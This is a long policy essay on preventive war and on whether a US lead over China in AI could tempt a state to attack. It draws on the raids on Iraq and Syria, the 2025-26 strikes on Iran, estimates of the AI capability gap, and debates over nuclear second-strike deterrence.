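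Reiter's argument depends on what would have happened without the raid, which nobody can know. French leaders might have been more lenient than Reiter expects, and France did refuse to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the attack. But the 15-year figure is hard to defend, because Iraq was still trying to build a bomb ten years after the raid, and stopping it took a much larger war and years of inspections.

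**Syria, 2007.** Israel's second peacetime raid looks more successful. Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel asked the United States to bomb it, but President George W. Bush declined, although he thought the mission would be straightforward. Israel then bombed the reactor before it became operational. Syria bulldozed the remains, few leaders condemned the attack, and nobody has found evidence that Syria built a replacement. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, so it is hard to say how much the raid delayed its nuclear program.

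**Iran, from June 2025.** By the time Israel attacked, Iran had enriched about 441 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent normally used in bombs. The evidence that it meant to build a weapon was weaker. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one, while Israel's government said Iran could build one within months. Israel had an unusually good opportunity to attack because its operations in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally.

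Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that Iran had recently declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years.

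The same two states attacked again eight months after the first campaign. Their airstrikes began on 28 February 2026, and President Trump's stated aims included ensuring that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). A preliminary peace deal in June did not end the fighting. In July, American intelligence analysts thought that continuing US strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026).

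The Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimated in June that Iran's programme was three to five years behind where it would have been. But nobody outside Iran can check this. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025 or seen the Isfahan plant. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported in October that the agency's figure for the uranium stockpile dates from the day of the first attack, and that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location. Experts think Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

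Fuhrmann and Kreps foresaw much of this in 2012. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work at one main site, while Iran had spread its programme over many sites, possibly including secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild what it lost. The attacks have probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but they have also left other governments knowing much less about how close Iran is to one, and fear arising from that uncertainty may lead a government to strike again.

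### What the statistical studies find

Case studies can mislead because scholars tend to choose dramatic cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to avoid this in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* by collecting every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests diverged.

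Past violence had a large effect, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* reports that other researchers obtained the same result from the original data and code. In a logistic model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, a coefficient of this size multiplies the odds by about 17. The 95 per cent interval for that multiplier runs from roughly 2 to more than 120, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

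Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation made states less willing to attack. This seems to conflict with the table above, in which fear of the consequences held back several governments. Such attacks are so rare that a statistical test can easily miss a real effect. Governments may also start to consider an attack because of the threat, and weigh the consequences only when they have to decide whether to carry it out. Participants' accounts seem to be a better guide to why a particular government held back, and they suggest that fear of the consequences mattered.

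Iran is a test case for the finding about past violence. In 2012 the two researchers thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024, when they exchanged missile and air attacks, and Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tests the theory on wars in general. Earlier studies had mostly measured past shifts in power, although the theory is about what leaders expect. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts to stand in for leaders' expectations. They found that as a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it.

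This directly supports the theory, with two limits. A statistical forecast can differ greatly from what leaders believed, as false windows show. War between any two states in a given year is also very rare, so its probability can rise considerably and still be small.

### Declining powers that retrenched

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 occasions since 1870 on which a great power fell in the ranking by economic size. In at least 11 of these, and perhaps as many as 15, the declining state retrenched by cutting military spending, giving up some of its commitments or relying more on allies. Six of the 15 later regained their former rank, while none of the states that refused to retrench did.

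Britain, for example, accommodated the rise of the United States. Around 1900 it gave way in several disputes in the Americas, reduced its naval presence there and allied with Japan to protect its interests in Asia. By then British leaders had little reason to think that the United States would attack them, so they could accept being overtaken.

These numbers probably understate how dangerous decline is when a state fears for its survival. Losing a place in an economic ranking may be gradual and fairly harmless, and some of the 18 states may never have felt that a window was closing. Retrenchment is also easier for a state whose rival is friendly or far away, so the states that chose it may already have been in less danger. The study is still useful because it selected states that declined, whether or not they fought, while lists of preventive wars include only cases where states fought.

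Waiting can also turn out badly. In 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which it had agreed to keep demilitarised, and Britain and France did not force them out. Three years later they had to fight a much stronger Germany. Levy argues that the British expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, which gave them a reason to buy time. The political scientist Scott Silverstone adds that British leaders feared a preventive war would leave Europe with an unstable settlement that many would regard as illegitimate. Many people have since concluded that Britain and France should have fought in 1936, although nobody can know how that war would have turned out.

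### What separates the cases that ended in an attack

Declining states often have a motive for preventive war, but only a minority act on it. The exact share is unknown because nobody has a complete list of windows. But most of the great powers in MacDonald and Parent's sample retrenched, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes in about seventy years. Leaders also exaggerate the preventive motive when they want public support for a war. Levy notes that American leaders used fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main argument for war in 1991 and 2003.

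A deadline seems to matter a lot. Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, argues that power shifts lead to war chiefly when leaders believe they have only a limited time to act, and that this pressure lasts about three years at most. In 1914 German leaders were three years from the completion of Russia's programme. Japan had less than two years of oil. Israel wanted to destroy Osirak before it started operating, since bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material. American officials in the late 1940s had no such deadline, and in the summer of 1949 they still thought they had years. But a deadline isn't enough by itself. American officials could see a Chinese test coming in the early 1960s and still did not attack.

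Most of the attackers also believed they had a plan that would work with losses they could accept. Germany expected to beat France in weeks, and Israel needed to destroy only one building in Iraq and one in Syria. The United States had no comparable plan against the Soviet Union in 1948, and its officials thought they had none against North Korea in 1994. Japan was the exception, because its leaders knew their odds were poor but thought the peace on offer was worse. A state may therefore attack because it expects to win or because its rival has left it no acceptable alternative.

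Hostility also affects whether a state attacks. Britain could accept the rise of the United States because it did not expect the Americans to use their strength against it. Israel had already fought Iraq, Syria and, by 2025, Iran, and its leaders saw a nuclear-armed Iraq, Syria or Iran as a grave threat.

An AI lead of a few months could create a deadline for attacking, and the United States and China are hostile enough for each to distrust how the other would use its strength. It is much less certain that either could attack successfully, since a state may be able to rebuild its data centres, as Iran might rebuild its enrichment plants. The timing would also be harder to judge. German officers could follow the progress of Russian railways, and Japanese officials could calculate when their oil would run out, but a government has no single measure for predicting when a rival will overtake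 it in AI.

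## How visible the shift is: measuring an AI lead

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro present a model in which a rival's military build-up leads to war only if the rival has a good chance of hiding it. One might expect nearly the opposite, since a state that can't see its advantage shrinking seems to have little reason to attack.

### Shifts that a rival chooses

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the shift in power is given. This assumption fits population growth, which a government cannot halt to satisfy a neighbour. If B's population is about to double, A can know the exact figures and still have a reason to fight, because B cannot prevent the shift. With better information, A could only estimate more accurately when the shift will happen.

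Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, such as a nuclear programme. A government chooses these investments, and they pay off only after a delay during which a rival can attack. So the government has to ask whether the programme would survive long enough to be worth starting.

Consider a simplified version with invented numbers. Building a weapon would use up 1 unit of B's resources, and finishing it would let B take 10 from A. An attack would stop the work, but A would lose 4 and B would lose 10. If A can see the work, it will attack, because it would lose 10 by waiting. B expects this and never starts, so the threat prevents the work without A having to attack.

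Suppose A notices the work only with probability q, and attacks only if it does. Building is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q − 1 to B, which is positive if q is below 0.45. A can therefore deter B without perfect intelligence, as long as its chance of discovering the work is above 45 per cent.

Below that level, B is tempted to build in secret and present A with a finished weapon. A knows this, so it is willing to attack without evidence once it puts the chance that B is building at 40 per cent, because a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 is as bad as the certain loss of 4 from attacking. B would gain nothing by building if A always attacked, and would always build if A never attacked without evidence, so in the stable outcome B sometimes builds and A sometimes attacks without evidence. In six out of ten of those attacks, B was building nothing. If A lost only 1 by attacking, the figure would be nine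 out of ten.

Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States expected to win easily and could not be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

If attacking meant higher losses for A, say 12, A would tolerate the weapon and B could build it openly. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position in the late 1940s, when the United States had no attack plan that was likely to bring victory.

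Russia's rearmament before 1914 is harder for the theory to explain. Russia chose to rearm, Germany could see it happening, and war still came. One explanation is that in the model the rising state is safe if it doesn't arm, whereas Russia had good reason to think that staying weak was dangerous too. Visibility may keep the peace only if the rising state can stop arming without putting itself in danger.

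### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

AI is more like a weapons programme than like population growth, because companies and governments decide to build data centres and train models, and much of the military benefit would come later. But advanced AI also earns money, so a government that gave it up would lose an industry as well as the military benefit. It would take a much more frightening threat to make a government do that than to make it give up a secret weapon.

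A main subject of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), is how well rivals can watch each other. Hardware is the easiest part to see. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate the supply of advanced chips. Large data centres also use a lot of land and electricity. Governments can therefore make informed estimates of how much computing power their rivals have.

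Even an exact count of chips would leave a lot unknown. A country can rent or run data centres abroad, which hides who controls them. The same chips can train a customer service assistant or a system for finding weaknesses in military networks, and outsiders can't see which. Better algorithms also let a developer get more out of the chips it has, and they are easy to hide because an algorithm can be short enough to write in a notebook.

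Released models are visible too. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so American officials can test them on their own computers. The best American models are closed, but outsiders can usually pay to use them. Outsiders can't test a model before its release unless the company gives them access. Brundage notes that companies used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testing before release often lasted only days or weeks. A return to longer delays would hide more of the lead.

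Spies may see more than the public does. Brundage cites an assessment that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical progress inside American projects. In the example above, q is probably high for a giant data centre and may be low for an algorithmic breakthrough, although good espionage would raise it.

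### Estimates of the American lead over China

All the published estimates compare released models. Most give the gap as the number of months since the best American model was about as good as the best Chinese model is now.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese score and calculated how long ago the leading American model last scored at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

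The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with an interval from about 141 to 147. Epoch AI also reported that the best American score had been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the interval covers about five months of American progress, which is most of the average lead.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber tasks, such as breaking into software, GLM-5.2 was similar to a model that Anthropic had released in February, four months before GLM-5.2.

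To reach these figures, CAISI used a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The results come with 95 per cent intervals, but those cover only the error within the chosen tests. They can't show how the gap would change with different tests, and it can change a lot:

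| What the test measures | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing problems in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's code | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The two sides score almost the same on mathematics, but the American model scores nearly twice as high on rewriting programs. The program-rewriting test is the only one of the five that CAISI keeps private. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so a private one is probably a better guide to real ability. Z.ai had ranked its model between two Anthropic models in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an Anthropic model older than either on a software test that CAISI had written.

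Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a similar gap for cyber tasks in July. It found that two recent open-weight models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed models (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The July comparison used 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer on extended tasks with many steps.

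The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the model's results depended heavily on who chose the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. The model looked much weaker in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI warned that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had an unusually wide uncertainty interval because it rested on a single set of tests.

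Other estimates use percentages. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in the gap looking small. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

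The 2026 estimates of the lead that are given in months range from about four to nine, a spread almost as large as the lead.

### Why the lead can shrink and grow at once

The American lead appeared almost gone by October when measured in percentages, but the estimates in months rose and fell without a clear trend, and the two sets of figures could both be accurate.

The percentage gap between two models' scores shrinks automatically as a test gets too easy for them. Suppose the best American model improves from 80 to 97 out of 100, and the best Chinese model from 68 to 94. The Chinese score was 15 per cent lower and is now 3 per cent lower. But the Chinese model used to make 1.6 times as many mistakes as the American one, and now it makes twice as many. This effect may explain some of the fall in the percentage gap during 2026, though the published figures don't show how much.

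A lead measured in months and the same lead measured in points can also move in opposite directions, because the speed of progress changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. A follower ten months behind a frontier that gains 6 points a year is 5 points behind. If the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year and the lag shrinks to seven months, the gap grows to about 8 points.

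In early 2026, the lead in AI may have roughly halved when measured in months while barely changing in points. In December 2025, the best American score was about 9 points above the best Chinese one, and no Chinese model had matched a model OpenAI released that April, a lag of about eight months. From January, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points but only four months. The comparison isn't exact, because the December figures compare Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI's compare open models with closed ones.

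The timing of releases also makes the measured lag rise and fall regularly. By Epoch AI's method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. If Chinese companies released a major model every six months, each four months behind, the measured lag would climb from four months to ten and then drop back to four. An official would therefore see a lead about to vanish just after a release and a comfortable lead just before the next one.

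A government thinking about a closing window can measure an AI lead in months or in points. The lead in months indicates how soon the follower could reach the leader's present ability. The lead in points is closer to a measure of what one side can do today that the other can't, although that difference may not amount to military power.

None of these figures shows what would happen if the leader changed its own behaviour. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on cyber tasks. If much of China's progress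 depends on following American models, China could get close behind without being able to overtake. An American official who extended the two countries' trend lines until they crossed would then wrongly conclude that the window was closing.

### Ambiguity, speed and belief

Specialists disagree about whether this uncertainty is the main danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks it is, and that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't judge how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Such governments assume the worst and may strike before they fall behind. Kreps compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

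Kreps argues that moving quickly towards AGI could be safer than moving slowly, provided that rivals can follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. She also expects AGI to help governments forecast how a rival would react to a sanction or a blockade, and so make fewer misjudgements.

Brundage regards the speed as dangerous. Companies in a close race already cut corners on safety and security, and governments would do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, and to set up hotlines and regular talks. With AI, the balance could change within weeks or months. Brundage thinks a government that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could face overwhelming pressure to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though in Levy's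 terms it is preventive.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer thought recent evidence pointed to shorter timelines. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short, as Kreps would like, but governments will also have little time to build the transparency her argument depends on.

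In Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden progress leads to war and visible progress does not, which supports Kreps on one point. But visibility prevents war in the model by making a threat of attack effective, and knowing more about a rival does not by itself make a state safer. If one side could see the other pulling ahead and could not stop it, better information would confirm its fears. Kreps also admits that transparency poses a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off.

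*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to develop a dangerous technology, each deciding how much performance to give up for safety. In the model, states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply to win if they learn that they are close. Making capabilities public lowers the overall risk except when decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, is high. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 98 per cent chance when it is 20.

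The disaster in this model is an accident with the technology, so the model is more relevant to Brundage's worry about cutting corners than to preventive attack. But a lead of a few months, in a race that both governments think will decide the balance of power, looks a lot like the exception.

The defence analyst Karl Mueller thinks the true pace of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. A government might attack because it expects AI to be able to disarm a nuclear power, even if AI never could. He advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI would do for it, but doubts that the US government could control what is said about AGI, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims when raising money.

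Beliefs can vary more when the evidence is this loose. In September, the headline of an agency story, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), presented China as catching up with the United States. An American official who wanted to argue that time was running out could cite that headline or the 3 per cent figure, while a colleague who wanted to wait could cite CAISI's eight-month figure from April. Chinese officials could choose from the same figures.

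For now, neither government seems to believe it faces a deadline. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. These views are reassuring in the short term, but they could also mean that a sudden American advance would come as a shock.

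### The missing threshold

Even a government with excellent intelligence would have to decide when to act. Israel could aim to destroy the Iraqi reactor before it started operating, but Mazarr argues that with AI there is no obvious point at which to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to arrive. The most popular candidate for a threshold is the point at which AI starts to improve itself. Delaney finds that fuzzy too, because developers can hand over research to AI gradually.

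This weakens the part of Debs and Monteiro's argument that predicts peace. A government can deter a rival from building a reactor by threatening to bomb it, but deterring a rival from adding slightly more computing power than it had last month is much harder. Suppose again that an attack costs 4 and that AI will eventually shift 10 from one side to the other, but in steps of 1. No single step is worth a war. A government that looked ahead could see that all the steps together were worth one, but it would lose little by waiting for one more step, and the same would be true next month.

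Delaney offers two replies. A vague threat can still deter: Russian pilots are more careful because they don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. A worried state could also begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage to show its rival where the limits are before anyone uses missiles. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the rival noticing the signal and reading it correctly. The rival may mistake a covert attack on a data centre for an ordinary fault.

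Without a threshold, a government has less reason to attack on any particular day, but it also can't be as confident that it is safe when nothing seems to be happening. Mazarr and two colleagues raised this second problem when they criticised MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposal for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They expected each side to study the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia, so that even an arbitrary event, such as an impressive new model or an intelligence report about a large data centre, could trigger an attack.

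Formal work on arms programmes suggests that the lack of a clear completion date for AI also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state receives imperfect information about a weaker state's weapons programme. In the model, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. Completion has a clear meaning for a bomb, yet the CIA was still wrong by nearly four years about the first Soviet test. Two analysts with identical information about an AI programme could disagree about the date because they disagree about what would count as finished.

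## Whether an AI lead shifts the balance of power enough

A lead of a few months in AI means that one country's models can do some things another's can't yet do, but it does not by itself change who would win a war. In Powell's model, preventive war makes sense only if a state's chance of winning is about to fall sharply, and the more destructive the war, the larger the fall has to be. A worried government therefore has to ask what its rival could do with better AI, and whether nuclear weapons would stop the rival from doing it. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capability.

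### What better AI might bring

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates expect AGI to give a state. It might provide offensive military and cyber power that no other state could resist, or defences that make the state invulnerable even to a large nuclear strike. It might also cause explosive economic growth or provide tools for manipulating a rival's political system from outside.

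All four depend on AI doing the work of vast numbers of talented people. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) write that the Allies had one Robert Oppenheimer in the Second World War, while a country with AGI might have tens of millions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, think that a country that alone had superintelligence might be as overwhelming to others as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

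They also describe lesser advantages, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure or a much better generation of drones. Either would help its owner enormously, but the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the two-period model, pL would come close to zero only if AI also removed that ability.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon, whose 1995 theory explains why a declining state might fight, doubts that AI can shift the balance of power that much. Fearon's chapter in the same collection bases this doubt on the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any first attack. A state with this ability can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army, so invading it is too dangerous however large the invader's advantage.

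North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its economy is minuscule, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 per cent of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed one great power's protection to survive a determined attack by another. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it can't safely invade and hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. If an advantage this large brings so little leverage, explosive growth from AI might not bring much more.

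The North Korean example is hard to interpret because American officials also held back from attacking in 1994, before North Korea had nuclear weapons, and because Seoul is close enough to the border for conventional missiles to devastate it. Russia may be a better example. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but that Russia can still respond to pressure on its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war.

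Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

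This affects how much a lead in AI matters. If AI doubled the effectiveness of a country's army, its rival's chance of winning would fall sharply in a conflict that works like a wrestling match. It might hardly change in one that works like an auction, because the rival could still do as much damage and would care just as much about its own survival. But an auction can end in nuclear war, and Fearon expects that risk to be highest over issues that both sides care about intensely, such as Taiwan.

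### Disarming a nuclear rival

AI could make size decisive again if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. Such an attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, and Fearon thinks too many things would have to go right.

Suppose the attack has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them work is only 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. A real attack could succeed despite some failures, but missing a single submarine could leave as many as 200 warheads intact.

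Nobody could rehearse the attack on the real target either. Air traffic controllers can learn from millions of flights, but a first strike would happen only once, so even a superintelligent system could not check its estimate of success against past results. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. A president who doubted this claim could not safely test it.

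The defender can also make the search harder, often cheaply. It can hide missile trucks under netting, build dummy ones and play recorded submarine noise underwater. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that with enough decoys, combining the sensor readings may be too hard for any computer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes his view that AI might even help the hider more than the searcher, by acting as a "fog of war machine".

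An attacker might instead try to disable the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon proposes isolating them more rigorously from other networks, and says the damage would probably be temporary. A government can also prepare for losing its command system. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

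This seems the weakest part of Fearon's case. CAISI's tests showed that AI can already exploit many flaws in a web browser's code. Launch networks are much better protected, but outsiders know little about their weaknesses. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command systems.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

A near-perfect missile defence would also remove a rival's second-strike capability. It would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about 30 minutes. Decoys are usually much cheaper than the interceptors wasted on them, and some missiles can change course unpredictably. Fearon treats randomness as a firm limit on AI, because if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no computer will have the information to predict the choice.

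Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and Fearon thinks a state that feared losing its deterrent might send small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon makes one exception, for a case where AI allows highly effective mind control and one side masters it first. Nuclear weapons might not help the other side then. This would be an extreme version of the political manipulation on Mueller's list. Fearon finds the scenario fanciful and expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, treats AI persuasion more seriously but still predicts that leaders with their own AI advisers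 would resist it.

### From an idea to a fielded weapon

A rival may also have years to prepare. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be much better at some things than others. Neither country would then gain absolute superiority by advancing on all fronts. That would make a disarming strike harder, because it needs several breakthroughs together. An AI-designed sensor that could find submarines would not be enough if mobile launchers remained hidden and missile defences remained poor.

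Useful ideas also have to be turned into weapons. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant new design for drone swarms. To use it, a country would have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train its armed forces, while officials and companies pursue conflicting interests. AI can't resolve these conflicts by calculation alone. The country that gains most may therefore be the one best at reorganising its arms industry, whether or not it has the best model.

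The American government estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, will take three years to build, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes that estimate as optimistic. A country six months ahead in AI would have to stay ahead for years to turn its lead into a shield, and its rival could watch the construction and build more missiles.

Mazarr's forecast of a gradual path could be wrong, because AI is already speeding up AI research and the small steps might follow one another within months. The delays Fearon describes look harder to avoid, since building factories and training take time even when new ideas come quickly.

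Some advances need no factory. For example, a country might suddenly get much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. Its rival would see nothing new and might not know that it needed to respond. Winter-Levy thinks windows of vulnerability open when AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was for a time surprisingly good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines, though it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

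### If the obstacle is only cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is perhaps the most direct challenge to Fearon. Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence has survived because defeating it costs too much, and that this could change by the mid-2030s if AI made military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country. The leader could then fill space with sensors and interceptors faster than its rival could add missiles.

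In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which makes defence a losing strategy. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could build ten for the price of one missile.

That is a hundredfold cut, however, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. One interceptor per missile would also not be enough, because interceptors in orbit are usually over the wrong part of the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million.

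A tenfold cut is ambitious. At the two rocket launch companies Pimpale examines, research accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both expenses, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects production costs to fall that far because design and testing make up most of the price of many components. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

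These figures make a cheap shield look unlikely soon, but they don't refute the general point. Fearon's argument depends partly on the defender being able to add decoys and missiles more cheaply than the attacker can counter them. A large enough lead in AI, kept for long enough, could reverse that cost advantage, especially against a country with little AI of its own.

### How reliable a first strike has to be

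A state might attack with less than complete certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory has to be. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

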